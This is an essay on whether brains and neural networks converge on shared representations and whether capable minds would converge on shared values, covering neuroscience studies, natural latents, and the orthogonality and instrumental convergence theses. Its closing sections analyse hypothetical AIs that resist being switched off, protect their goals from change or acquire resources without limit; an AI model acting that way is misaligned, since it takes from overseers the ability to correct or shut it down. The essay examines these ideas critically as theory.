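In 2014, Daniel Yamins and his collaborators reported that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much as neurons do in the monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) recounts that a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict their activity. Many researchers concluded that the need to recognise objects had shaped this part of the brain. Networks that learn without labels have since matched IT neurons well too, so object recognition may not be the only task that produces this similarity.

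Rosa Cao and Yamins offered a general explanation in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021). Under their contravariance principle, a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two systems that solve it are likely to be more alike. Many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand categories despite changes of angle, distance and lighting.

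Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. It follows that the harder task has no more solutions than the easier one, a principle they acknowledge is a tautology. But, as with Huh and colleagues' argument about the number of tasks, the harder task's solutions needn't be more alike than the easier task's. Suppose the solutions to an easy task lie at 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10 on a line, and only those at 0 and 10 solve a harder one. The average distance between two solutions is 4.4 for the easy task and 10 for the harder one.

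The principle also doesn't apply to every feature of a brain. A lineage may have kept one solution because of its history, although others would have worked as well. In that case we have no reason to expect a network to find the same one. Cao and Yamins also accept that evolution works within limits on energy, growth and materials that a modeller doesn't face.

Yamins and Nayebi try to supply the missing step with theorems about networks in which each unit outputs max(t, 0), where t is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. They distinguish weak alignment, in which a linear map and a shift turn one network's activity into the other's, from strong alignment, in which single units match up to a change of scale. Suppose two networks are weakly aligned both before and after a layer of such units. Each unit stays at zero until its sum passes a threshold and then rises, so it puts a bend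 in the next layer's activity at that point. A linear map can stretch and mix activities, but it can't remove a bend. If the next layers are linearly related, the bends must coincide, so the units that cause them must match. The matched share is at least

m/d,

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number that any network of that design needs for the task. If the task needs 600 units out of 800, at least 75 per cent match.

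A second theorem shows that if two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer and neither has redundant units, alignment extends back through the earlier layers, except for a set of weight settings with zero volume. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and networks is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks.

That conclusion depends on conditions nobody has checked in a brain. It requires minimal networks, and Yamins and Nayebi can only speculate that brains are close to minimal because spare neurons use energy. The exceptions have zero volume, but that matters only if training doesn't favour them, and the experiments on random sampling showed that volume can be a poor guide to where training ends. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour the exceptions, but leave the question open. They cite some direct support for the principle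 from Ann Huang and others, who trained recurrent networks (networks that feed their activity back into themselves) from different starting weights. On harder tasks, the networks' activity was more alike, although their weights differed more.

### Changing one thing at a time

Most comparisons with brains use networks that others have already trained, which differ in size, data and objective all at once. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues instead trained eight versions of DINOv3, Meta's image network, from scratch for *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025). DINOv3 learns from unlabeled pictures, so it isn't given any categories. The researchers compared the networks' activity with fMRI recordings from eight people, who each saw 10,000 scenes, and with MEG recordings from four people, who saw 22,500 pictures.

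In the largest network, with 7 billion weights, training raised the average encoding score across voxels from 0.03 to 0.09. The best voxel reached 0.45, so the network predicted about a fifth of the variation in that voxel's responses. Size made a smaller difference than training. Among four networks trained in the same way, the score rose from 0.096 with 21 million weights to 0.107 with 1.1 billion, a gain of 11 per cent for about fifty times as many weights. The largest network's 0.09 doesn't fit this trend, perhaps because the averages cover different sets of voxels.

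The order of processing also matched. Early layers best predicted the first stages of the visual cortex, and late layers best predicted regions further forward, although the correlation between a region's best layer and its distance from the primary visual cortex (V1) was only 0.38. Timing matched more closely, with early layers predicting the brain's first responses to a picture and late layers predicting its later ones. The paper gives this correlation as 0.96 in the text and 0.84 in a caption. Before training, the correlations for distance and timing were both negative, so the layered structure alone can't explain the order.

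Raugel and colleagues also found that the network came to resemble V1 early in training and the prefrontal cortex much later. The later it came to match a region, the more that region tends to expand between infancy and adulthood, with a correlation of 0.88. They suggest that networks might therefore model how a child's brain matures. This suggestion goes somewhat beyond the data, which come from adults and cover only a few regions. Regions further forward in the brain tend to be thicker, slower and later to mature, so several of the reported correlations may reflect a single trend from back to front.

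### Pictures, captions and language

If brains and networks both represent the world rather than just pictures of it, a network trained only on text should match some of the brain's responses to pictures. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) tested this by using representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare 37 vision and language models with fMRI recordings from the same eight people. The language models were given captions in place of the pictures.

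They first looked for regions where different people's brains organised the scenes in similar ways. They found two main routes beyond the early visual cortex. One runs along the underside of the brain and represents the layout of scenes, while the other runs along the side and represents people, animals and what they are doing. Vision models matched both routes, and matched best in the regions where people were most alike. Part of this pattern may come from recording quality, because a noisy region will match poorly both between people and with the models.

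Language models matched the brain mainly along the side route, where they scored higher than the vision models. Their scores were close to zero or negative in the early visual cortex and along the underside. So in some places, the brain's response to a picture partly resembles a representation learned from text alone. The resemblance may be shallow, though. A language model's score at its first layer almost completely predicted its highest score (r = 0.97), which suggests that much of the match comes from which things the caption mentions rather than how the sentence relates them. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla note that other researchers have also found matches along the underside, using models trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together.

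López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies of language models, 22 of which used linear maps. They reasoned that if models and brains are both approaching one representation of reality, as Huh and colleagues proposed for networks, then larger models and models trained on more tasks should match brains better. Several of the studies found that larger models did match better, and in one the match score rose with the logarithm of the number of weights.

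But larger models also have more units, which gives the linear map more parameters to fit. When Lin and others compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Gröger and colleagues found the same kind of problem when comparing networks with one another. The evidence on whether training on more tasks improves the match is also mixed. One team tested 25 models and found that training them to follow many kinds of instruction improved the match by 6 per cent on average, while another found no significant gain after controlling for size.

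López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the hypothesis. It does support a real similarity between models and brains, since activity in language regions still matched the models after researchers accounted for individual words and for how well the model predicted the next one. The evidence that models steadily become more like the brain as they improve is weaker. Eghbal Hosseini and others found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. Beyond that point, models that predicted text better did not match the brain more closely.

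Language models are also a poor test of independent origins, because they learned from human writing.

### Better vision, worse models of the brain

For some years, image networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the activity of IT neurons. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys and found that this had stopped. Networks that scored higher on ImageNet generally predicted the neurons' activity less well, and one with 84.9 per cent accuracy predicted it no better than one with 74.3 per cent. Training without labels, or training to resist misleading changes to a picture, made no difference.

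Those recordings covered only 14 pictures for each monkey and came from areas that respond strongly to faces. But the same decline appeared in three other sets of IT recordings on Brain-Score, a public benchmark for models of the visual system. Linsley and colleagues (2025) put the turning point on Brain-Score at about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. A 2023 network that outperformed people on ImageNet matched IT no better than a small network from 2019.

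One explanation is that the most accurate networks use clues that monkeys and people don't. In the 2023 study, the monkeys' neurons responded to faces, other objects and things associated with faces, while the best-fitting units of highly accurate networks often responded to the background. Players of an online game marked the parts of pictures that they thought identified the object. As networks became more accurate, their agreement with these marks rose at first and then fell steeply.

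This seems to contradict the contravariance principle. Reaching 85 per cent on ImageNet is harder than reaching 75 per cent in Cao and Yamins's sense, because every network that reaches 85 per cent also reaches 75. Yet the networks that reach 85 per cent resemble the brain less. The principle can still hold if a monkey's visual system wouldn't reach 85 per cent itself, because the brain then isn't one of the solutions to the harder task, and the networks that solve it have no reason to resemble the brain. The principle applies only when both systems solve the same task, and sorting web photographs into a thousand categories may approximate a monkey's task only up to a certain level of accuracy.

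The decline doesn't directly contradict the results from DINOv3 either. Raugel's team varied the size and training of one family of networks and compared them with human fMRI, whereas Linsley's teams compared very different networks by their accuracy and used recordings from monkeys' neurons. More training may make one kind of network more like the brain, even while the changes in method that raise accuracy on ImageNet make networks less like it. Testing the DINOv3 family on the monkey recordings would help settle this.

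### What networks ignore

Two systems can also differ in what they ignore. A mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light, because the eye discards the difference. Such pairs are called metamers. Networks have metamers too. For example, a unit that adds the brightness of two pixels responds the same way to (1, 9) and (5, 5).

To make a metamer for a whole network, researchers can start with noise and adjust it until it produces the same activity at a chosen layer as, say, a photograph of a dog. If the network discards the same information as human vision, the result should look like a dog to us. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied such metamers for sight and hearing in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, and found that people could not recognise stimuli that the networks treated as the same as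 natural ones.

A network can have such metamers and still get a high encoding score, because researchers normally fit and test the linear map on natural pictures. These tests don't show how the two systems would respond to patterns that never occur in nature. One can fairly defend the claim that brains and networks represent ordinary scenes alike by arguing that such patterns don't matter, since neither evolution nor training prepared either system for them. That argument is weaker support for the claim that they see in the same way, which should also cover unfamiliar cases.

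### Grid cells and the modeller's choices

Rats and other mammals have neurons called grid cells, each of which fires when the animal is at any point on a triangular lattice across the floor. Several teams trained artificial networks to track their position from their own movements, and found units with similar patterns. The task itself seemed to lead both brains and networks to the same unusual solution.

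In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They showed that whether the grid-like units appear depends on the modeller's choices, so learning to track position isn't enough to explain them. Other researchers have since looked for conditions that produce them. *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) derives grid cells from what it describes as minimal constraints, and *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) obtains them by adding a condition that ties distances in the network's activity to distances travelled. Either could be a good theory of why brains have grid cells, but then the added constraint and the task would together explain the match.

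The modeller's choices can make a resemblance to the brain look more common than it is. Suppose that 5 out of 100 reasonable training set-ups produce grid-like units, and researchers publish only those 5. Every published network would then resemble the brain, although the process measure over reasonable set-ups gives grid-like units a weight of only 5 per cent. A resemblance that a modeller aimed for can still suggest how the brain might work, but to count it as convergence, we need to know how often it appears when nobody is aiming for it.

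### How much comes from human choices

The evidence for convergence is strongest in the early stages of vision. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to edges at a particular angle, and the first layers of AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012, learned filters that do the same. Its designers trained it only to name the objects in photographs. They gave it small filters that scan the image, roughly as the visual cortex does, but they didn't specify what the filters should detect.

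Raugel and colleagues tested how much the choice of training pictures matters. They trained three networks of the same design, each on 10 million pictures of one kind: everyday photographs, satellite images, or microscope images of cells. All three became more like the brain as they trained, which suggests that some visual features are useful for almost any natural picture. But the network trained on everyday photographs matched the brain best, even in V1. The researchers suggest this is because human brains developed among similar scenes. The test pictures were also everyday scenes, though, so the other two networks may have scored worse partly because those pictures were unlike their training pictures.

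The network's design also contributes, since DINOv3 already had a third of its final encoding score before any training. All the trained versions share that design, so the experiment can't show how a very different kind of network would have turned out.

At later stages of visual processing, more of the similarity between networks and brains depends on human input. Linsley's group improved the match with inferotemporal cortex by penalizing networks during training for relying on different parts of a picture from those that people had marked. All six networks kept their ordinary designs, so the earlier mismatch came more from their data and training than from their architecture. But people partly taught the networks this closer match, and we can't count that part as convergence. The order of processing is better evidence, since it appeared in DINOv3 without labels or human marks. Nobody can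 run an equivalent of the satellite-image experiment for language, because there is no large body of natural text that people didn't write.

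## When two systems share a concept

Two systems share a concept such as *dog* only if they extend it to new cases in the same way. The similarity scores for brains and networks measure the geometry of their internal activity, meaning which items lie close together. A brain and a network can therefore score as similar, and even sort familiar pictures the same way, without sharing the concept.

Suppose two networks learn to separate edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Every edible mushroom in their training photographs is brown with a smooth cap, and every poisonous one is red with a rough cap. Each network's single hidden unit outputs 0 for the edible mushrooms and 1 for the poisonous ones, so the two networks represent these photographs with the same geometry and classify them identically. But one unit responds to colour and the other to texture, so the first network classifies a red mushroom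 with a smooth cap as poisonous, while the second classifies it as edible.

No similarity score based on the training photographs could detect the difference, because the two systems' activity is identical on those photographs. Metamers show that real networks can also match humans on natural images but differ on other images.

### Grue, flies and dots

We could tell the mushroom networks apart because we knew which trait to vary. In general, though, we can test only finitely many cases, and there are always many concepts that fit those cases but differ on others. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in the 1950s with an invented colour word. Something is "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before 2030. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who uses "green" and someone who uses "grue" have therefore agreed about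 every emerald to date, but they expect emeralds first examined from 2030 onwards to be different colours.

How simple a concept is depends on the language we start from, as the length of a program does. Grue seems artificial to us because its definition mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before 2030, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green", which to her means grue if examined before 2030 and otherwise bleen.

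Goodman answered that we rely on words that have worked in past predictions. This describes what we do, but it gives no reason to expect a mind with a different past to rely on the same words. The physics of sensors may help more, since a detector for green needs to respond only to light, while a detector for grue also needs a clock. That makes grue an unlikely concept for an animal or a network. The sensor argument doesn't help with the mushrooms, where both rules are about equally simple.

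A frog snaps at flies but also at other small dark dots, such as pellets, so it is unclear whether the internal state they trigger represents flies or flies-or-pellets. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, published in July 2026, Landau and Keren use it to argue against the Platonic hypothesis. A brain state that occurs when someone sees a dog also correlates with a pattern of reflected light and an image on the retina, and a horse in poor light may trigger it too. Correlation alone doesn't determine which of these the state represents. Similarity between two networks' kernels shows only that the networks relate their inputs in similar ways, which would be true whatever their states represented. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence fits the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful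 structures.

Landau and Keren look for an answer in theories that tie content to function. In the classical version, a state represents what evolution selected it to indicate. Donald Davidson's Swampman is a problem for that version because he is an exact duplicate of a man, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp, and has no evolutionary history. Nicholas Shea replies that Swampman's states could acquire content once he began to learn from his successes and failures, and the same could be true of a trained network. They therefore want researchers to study what the later parts of a network do with a state.

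Their objection is strong against anyone who infers content from geometry, but weaker against the claim that two systems share a concept in the sense used here. Two frogs that snap at flies and pellets, and ignore snails, sort things the same way whether we describe their target as flies or as dots. We can test whether they keep agreeing without deciding which description is right. But their agreement wouldn't show that they had found categories that exist in nature, since both frogs could be making the same mistake.

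### Natural latents

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect different minds to continue in the same way. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that some compact summaries of the world are natural, in that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on them. For example, a mouse fleeing a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is running, but not how each of the cat's hairs is moving, because the effects of those movements are lost in noise before they reach the mouse. The same would be true for most other creatures near the cat, whatever they wanted.

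Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of this precise. A latent is a quantity that a mind uses to explain its observations. Let X₁ and X₂ be observations of two parts of the world. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know Λ, one part tells us nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. We can recover Λ from either part alone.

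The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. It is redundant because we can estimate it accurately from any fair-sized portion of the gas. It also satisfies mediation, since once we know the temperature, the exact state of the molecules in one portion gives us almost no information about a distant portion. Many chaotic collisions have erased every other connection between them.

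The main theorem concerns two minds, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent that satisfies mediation, but the latents may otherwise be completely different. Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural.

To see why, suppose first that Alice's latent is natural. Bob's latent must capture everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice's latent can be recovered from either part, so it is among the things they have in common, and Bob's latent must determine it. For the converse, Bob's latent might be a full record of X₁, which satisfies mediation because X₁ can't add anything to a full record of itself. It might also be a full record of X₂. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if it can be recovered from each part alone.

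The theorem also holds approximately, as Wentworth and Lorell show with a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same majority unless the coin is almost fair. If every bias is equally likely at the start, seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a toss-up. The theorem then guarantees that someone who describes the coin by its bias can work out Carol's majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

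An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts obey a strict constraint and are otherwise independent. The heights of a brother and sister are correlated, for example, but neither height reveals exactly what the two have in common. Many everyday concepts may have the same problem, unlike temperature.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that the minds being compared already make the same predictions. It doesn't apply to someone who expects newly examined emeralds to be blue from 2030, because her predictions differ from ours. If she made our predictions but expressed them in terms of grue and bleen, she could translate them into our words by looking at the date. The theorem therefore helps us translate between minds that agree about what they will observe, but it doesn't help us predict whether minds that disagree will come to agree.

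The translation may also work in only one direction. If Bob's latent is a record of every molecule in one portion of the gas, it determines the temperature, but Bob may never have calculated it. Wentworth and Lorell reply informally that a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so systems that can store or transmit only a little information will tend to use it. This is plausible, but they haven't proved it.

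Critics of Wentworth's earlier work raised two further problems in 2023. First, a function can exist but be impossible to compute in practice. For example, Bob's latent might be an encrypted version of Alice's, which contains the same information but is useless without the key. Second, whether a latent is natural depends on how we divide up the world. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Either particle's position reveals the side, so the information is redundant. That redundancy disappears if we instead describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, because only the midpoint reveals the side. Defenders reply that physical influence is local, which favours describing each region of space separately. But physicists often use midpoints too, and the 2025 theorem still assumes that Alice and Bob divide up the world in the same way.

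The critics also complained that the early theorems relied on infinite limits and that there had been few experiments. Approximate versions of the theorems have since largely resolved the first problem. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten people work on the agenda full time. It also lists newer theories, including Sam Eisenstat's "condensation".

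It is also unclear what would refute the hypothesis. If we find systems that don't share an abstraction, a defender can answer that the claim was only about a "wide variety" of systems. To make the hypothesis testable, we would need a measure that assigns a weight to each system.

### Odd one out

Much of the evidence about how people and machines sort objects comes from one task, in which the subject sees three objects and picks the one least like the others. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a collection of such choices about 1,854 kinds of object. Whether two objects are grouped together can depend on the third. Tomato and milk might go together when the third is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

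From these choices, researchers can estimate a list of non-negative numbers, x, for each object. As *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) sets out, the probability that k is the odd one out is

exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

Suppose there are two dimensions, food and drink. Tomato is (2, 0), milk and wine are both (1, 2), and table is (0, 0). Among tomato, milk and table, table is the odd one out with a probability of 79 per cent. If wine replaces table, tomato is the odd one out with a probability of 91 per cent.

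Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million such choices from AI models. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, the models were ChatGPT-3.5, which handles only text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes pictures. The choices yielded 66 dimensions, many with clear meanings, such as being an animal or having a fine pattern. The dimensions resembled those from human choices and matched activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations share important features with ours, though they are not identical.

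This is good evidence that the models sort familiar objects much as people do. Because the models learned from human writing, it is only weak evidence that they converged with people independently. It also doesn't show how they would sort something new.

The match is also incomplete. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates that, given how much people agree with one another, human choices can be predicted with at most about 68 per cent accuracy. Its language-model representations fell short of that. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared odd-one-out choices with two other tasks, listing an object's features and rating the similarity of pairs. People's answers implied much the same structure in all three. GPT-3's odd-one-out choices closely matched the human structure, but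 its answers weren't very consistent across the tasks. So a model can match people on one task without having a stable concept behind its answers, although GPT-3 is now several generations old.

Image networks can make the same choices as people for different reasons. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, 2024) derived 68 dimensions from human choices and 70 from VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. The similarities between images computed from the two sets of dimensions had a correlation of 0.55. The human dimensions were mostly about what things are, whereas many of the network's were about how things look, or a mixture of both. One of the network's dimensions seemed to be about animals, but it was also high for cages and mesh, and low for some pictures of animals. If we saw only its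 top pictures, we might call this dimension "animal", just as we might say that the frog detects flies.

The team then removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered to each choice. In a sizeable share of cases, people and the network picked the same object but relied on different dimensions. Four other networks also relied more on appearance than people did.

In a follow-up from May 2026, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues examined which dimensions recur in different networks. They used 22,248 pictures to extract 50 dimensions from each of 162 image networks, then scored how well each dimension matched those in other networks, from about 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The highest score was 0.54, compared with about 0.84 for repeated analyses of the same network. People could not interpret 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions,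 compared with only 4 per cent of the most shared. About 80 per cent of the most shared dimensions were at least partly about kinds of thing rather than appearance alone.

This is compatible with the 2024 result if each network combines a shared, more conceptual part with a part of its own. Dimensions specific to one network contributed about as much to its similarities between images as the shared ones did. Untrained networks scored close to chance, so a common architecture can't explain the agreement by itself, and no single difference in design, data, objective or size explained which dimensions recurred. Networks with more shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgements better, though people had chosen the training images, which may have contributed to this.

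### Temperature, weeds and fairness

If natural latents explain why concepts converge, physical concepts should be the most likely to converge. Temperature fits the theory well, and so does the concept of an object, because the parts of a stone move together and any of them shows where the whole stone is going. Number fits less well, because the redundancy condition fails. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle are on the floor, no single one of them shows that there are three things. The better evidence for convergence on number is that counting is useful for many purposes, and that animals as different as chicks and people have some sense of quantity.

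Other concepts depend on someone's interests. Grass is food for a cow but not for us, and a dandelion is a weed on a lawn but a crop on a salad farm. A chemist could analyse the dandelion completely without learning that it is a weed. When people pick the odd one out from a set of objects, their choices reflect such interests too. *Mental representations of objects reflect the ways in which we interact* (2020) notes that the dimensions behind these choices include whether we can tie something or put things in it.

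Even a mind that never gardens might need the concept of a weed to predict which plants a gardener will pull up. Institutions can make a concept easier to learn. The fence, the map and the deeds all record the boundary between two farms, which gives it the redundancy of a natural latent even though it appears in no law of physics. Minds that have to predict people could well converge on concepts like these, but a mind on a planet without people would have no use for them.

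What a system learns about a concept seems to depend heavily on how much of that concept gets into the data. The available evidence doesn't divide neatly into physical and interest-dependent concepts. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that image networks represented food and animals well but royal and sports-related objects poorly. Food depends on our interests, but it often has a recognisable look, while a photograph of a throne shows little of what makes it royal. Language models do worse on the physical side. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. They found that models without sensory experience recovered the features that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not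 those that do.

Fairness is harder still, because people use the word for different standards. Suppose three people work for one, two and three hours and earn £60 between them. An equal division gives each of them £20, while payment by the hour gives them £10, £20 and £30. One person's judgements therefore don't reveal the standard everyone uses. A capable mind might learn several concepts of fairness and who uses which, and there may be no single concept for all minds to converge on.

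### Understanding fairness without caring about it

Even if two systems share a concept of fairness, only one of them may value it. Imagine two agents that use the same function to rate how fair a division of money is. The first always chooses the division with the highest rating. The second chooses whichever division gives it the most money, and uses the ratings only to predict who will complain. The agents would rate every division the same, so they pass the strictest test for sharing a concept. To find out which one values fairness, we would have to see what each chooses when a fair division costs it money.

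Some philosophers would deny that the second agent has the concept. On their view, anyone who sincerely judges something unfair is at least slightly moved against it, so this agent only knows what people *call* unfair. We can adopt their usage without changing any prediction about the agent. It can still sort cases as we do, and we still can't infer its choices from how it sorts them.

A more practical objection is that an indifferent system may not learn the concept properly. If it needs fairness only to predict complaints, it might instead learn which divisions provoke complaints. The two concepts mostly agree, because people often protest when they notice that they have been treated unfairly. They differ when an employer secretly pays one worker less than another for the same job. We could describe such a case to the system and ask whether the pay is fair. If it answered correctly in many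 such cases, we would have good evidence that it understood fairness, but not that it would pay the two workers equally.

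## Arguments for and against the convergence of values

A system can understand fairness without caring about it, so two minds could share every concept and still want different things. To show that values converge, we need a reason why capable minds would come to want the same things. People have proposed four: almost all goals require similar means, cooperation is beneficial, careful reflection may lead everyone to the same conclusions, and machines that learn from human writing may pick up human motives as well as knowledge.

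### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The best-known reason to doubt convergence is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines it as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. An AI could be extremely skilled in this sense and use all of that skill to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculate digits of pi.

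Bostrom draws some support for the orthogonality thesis from David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. On that view, an AI could learn every fact and still have no wish to help us. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, an AI might be a superb planner and yet lack the ability to understand them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will come on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild headache on a Wednesday. We might call him irrational, but he could still be very good at planning how to get what he wants.

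There are some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated motives, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid and can alter itself may not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not what would be easy to build. This is easy to miss, because "orthogonal" can also mean uncorrelated. Suppose that two training methods each produce 1,000 AIs, half of them highly capable:

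| | Capable, cares about people | Capable, doesn't care | Less capable, cares | Less capable, doesn't care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Method B | 495 | 5 | 250 | 250 |

Every combination occurs under both methods, so both fit the thesis. Under method A, an AI's capability gives no information about whether it cares about people, whereas 99 per cent of the capable AIs from method B care. The thesis would still hold if every capable AI from method B cared about people, as long as some other process could produce one that didn't. We therefore need a process measure to say how likely a capable AI is to share our values.

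Bostrom makes one claim about likelihood, that an AI with a single simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values. This doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis, so it needs separate evidence. He wrote it before large language models, which start by imitating people who have complicated values. The models may or may not come to hold those values, but a single simple goal is no longer the obvious starting point for an AI.

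### Similar means for different ends

Many agents would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, whatever their final goals. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called such tendencies "drives" and expected sufficiently advanced AIs of any design to have them unless someone deliberately counteracted them. He later illustrated several of them with chess in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). An agent whose goal is to play good chess should try to get more resources if they would improve its play, and should resist any change of goal that would mean less chess.

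Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Staying in operation is one such goal. Suppose an AI wants a disease cured within ten years, and the chance is 60 per cent if it keeps working and 20 per cent if someone switches it off. It has a strong reason to stay on, even if it places no value on its own survival. An AI that wants paperclips could have the same reason to stay on.

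An AI loses its reason to keep itself running if doing so makes no difference to its goal. If an exact copy could take over its work, it would not need to protect itself. Bostrom thinks that keeping the goal intact matters more to such an AI than keeping any particular machine running. But an agent might sometimes change its own goals. For example, it might make itself really care about keeping promises, because others will then trust it and offer it better deals.

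The case for acquiring resources also depends on the circumstances. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the AI never has a reason to stop if using resources has no downside and it has nothing better to do. If each extra check had a modest downside, the AI would soon have a reason to stop. Bostrom also notes that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology or whose rivals have already taken the available resources.

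Agents with different goals can be more likely to conflict if they value the same means. Kant gives the example of Francis I of France, who declared that he wanted what the Emperor Charles wanted, which was Milan. If one AI wants energy to calculate pi and another wants it to cure diseases, both value energy, but neither can use what the other has taken.

It is also unclear how general the convergence on means is. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds that nobody has yet given a satisfactory general formal statement of the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, or a formal argument for it. It reports that J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. Individual examples are persuasive, but to generalize from them to "most goals", we would have to assign weights to the goals and to the situations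 in which agents pursue them.

Heylighen (2026) makes a broader objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He argues that an agent with one overriding goal would face a hopeless amount of calculation. To eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider an endless list of threats, such as hurricanes, termites, rust and software bugs, and how the remedies affect one another. Replacing wood with metal, for example, prevents termite damage but makes rust a problem. Animals avoid this difficulty because evolution gave them many separate tendencies, such as fear, hunger and disgust, which direct their attention to what matters and limit one another.

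This is a good argument against perfect optimisers. But an agent can notice one obstacle without having a complete list of them. A woman who wants to see her grandchildren grow up looks both ways before she crosses the road, even though she has never listed everything that could kill her. If she has many other goals, she still has a reason to stay alive, because doing so helps with most of them. Heylighen's point about competing tendencies is a stronger objection to the idea that an AI would pursue resources *without limit*, because some of its other goals might stop it.

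### Means that turn into ends

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, draws on the philosopher Nick Land to argue that shared means could become shared final values. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, and that an AI could understand human morality without adopting it. But it argues that among agents that arise, improve themselves and compete in rich environments, selection favours those whose goals serve intelligence itself, such as understanding more and keeping more options open.

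A petty goal, such as making paperclips, takes resources to maintain. As an AI's picture of the world changes, it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip in terms of its new physics. It also has to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips, while its rivals accept them. If this burden slows its growth by 1 per cent per generation, then after 100 generations it will have about 37 per cent of the resources of an otherwise identical rival without the burden, and after 1,000 generations about 0.004 per cent.

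But a paperclip maximiser could put off making paperclips and spend a thousand generations on science and computing power, because they will lead to more paperclips in the end. Meanwhile, it would behave just like an agent that loves knowledge for its own sake. Its only disadvantage would be having to remember and protect its goal, which might take almost no extra resources. The essay answers that selection also tests whether a set of motives holds up when an agent reflects on itself and meets the unexpected. That may be so, but the argument works only if the disadvantage is not negligible, and nobody has measured how large it is.

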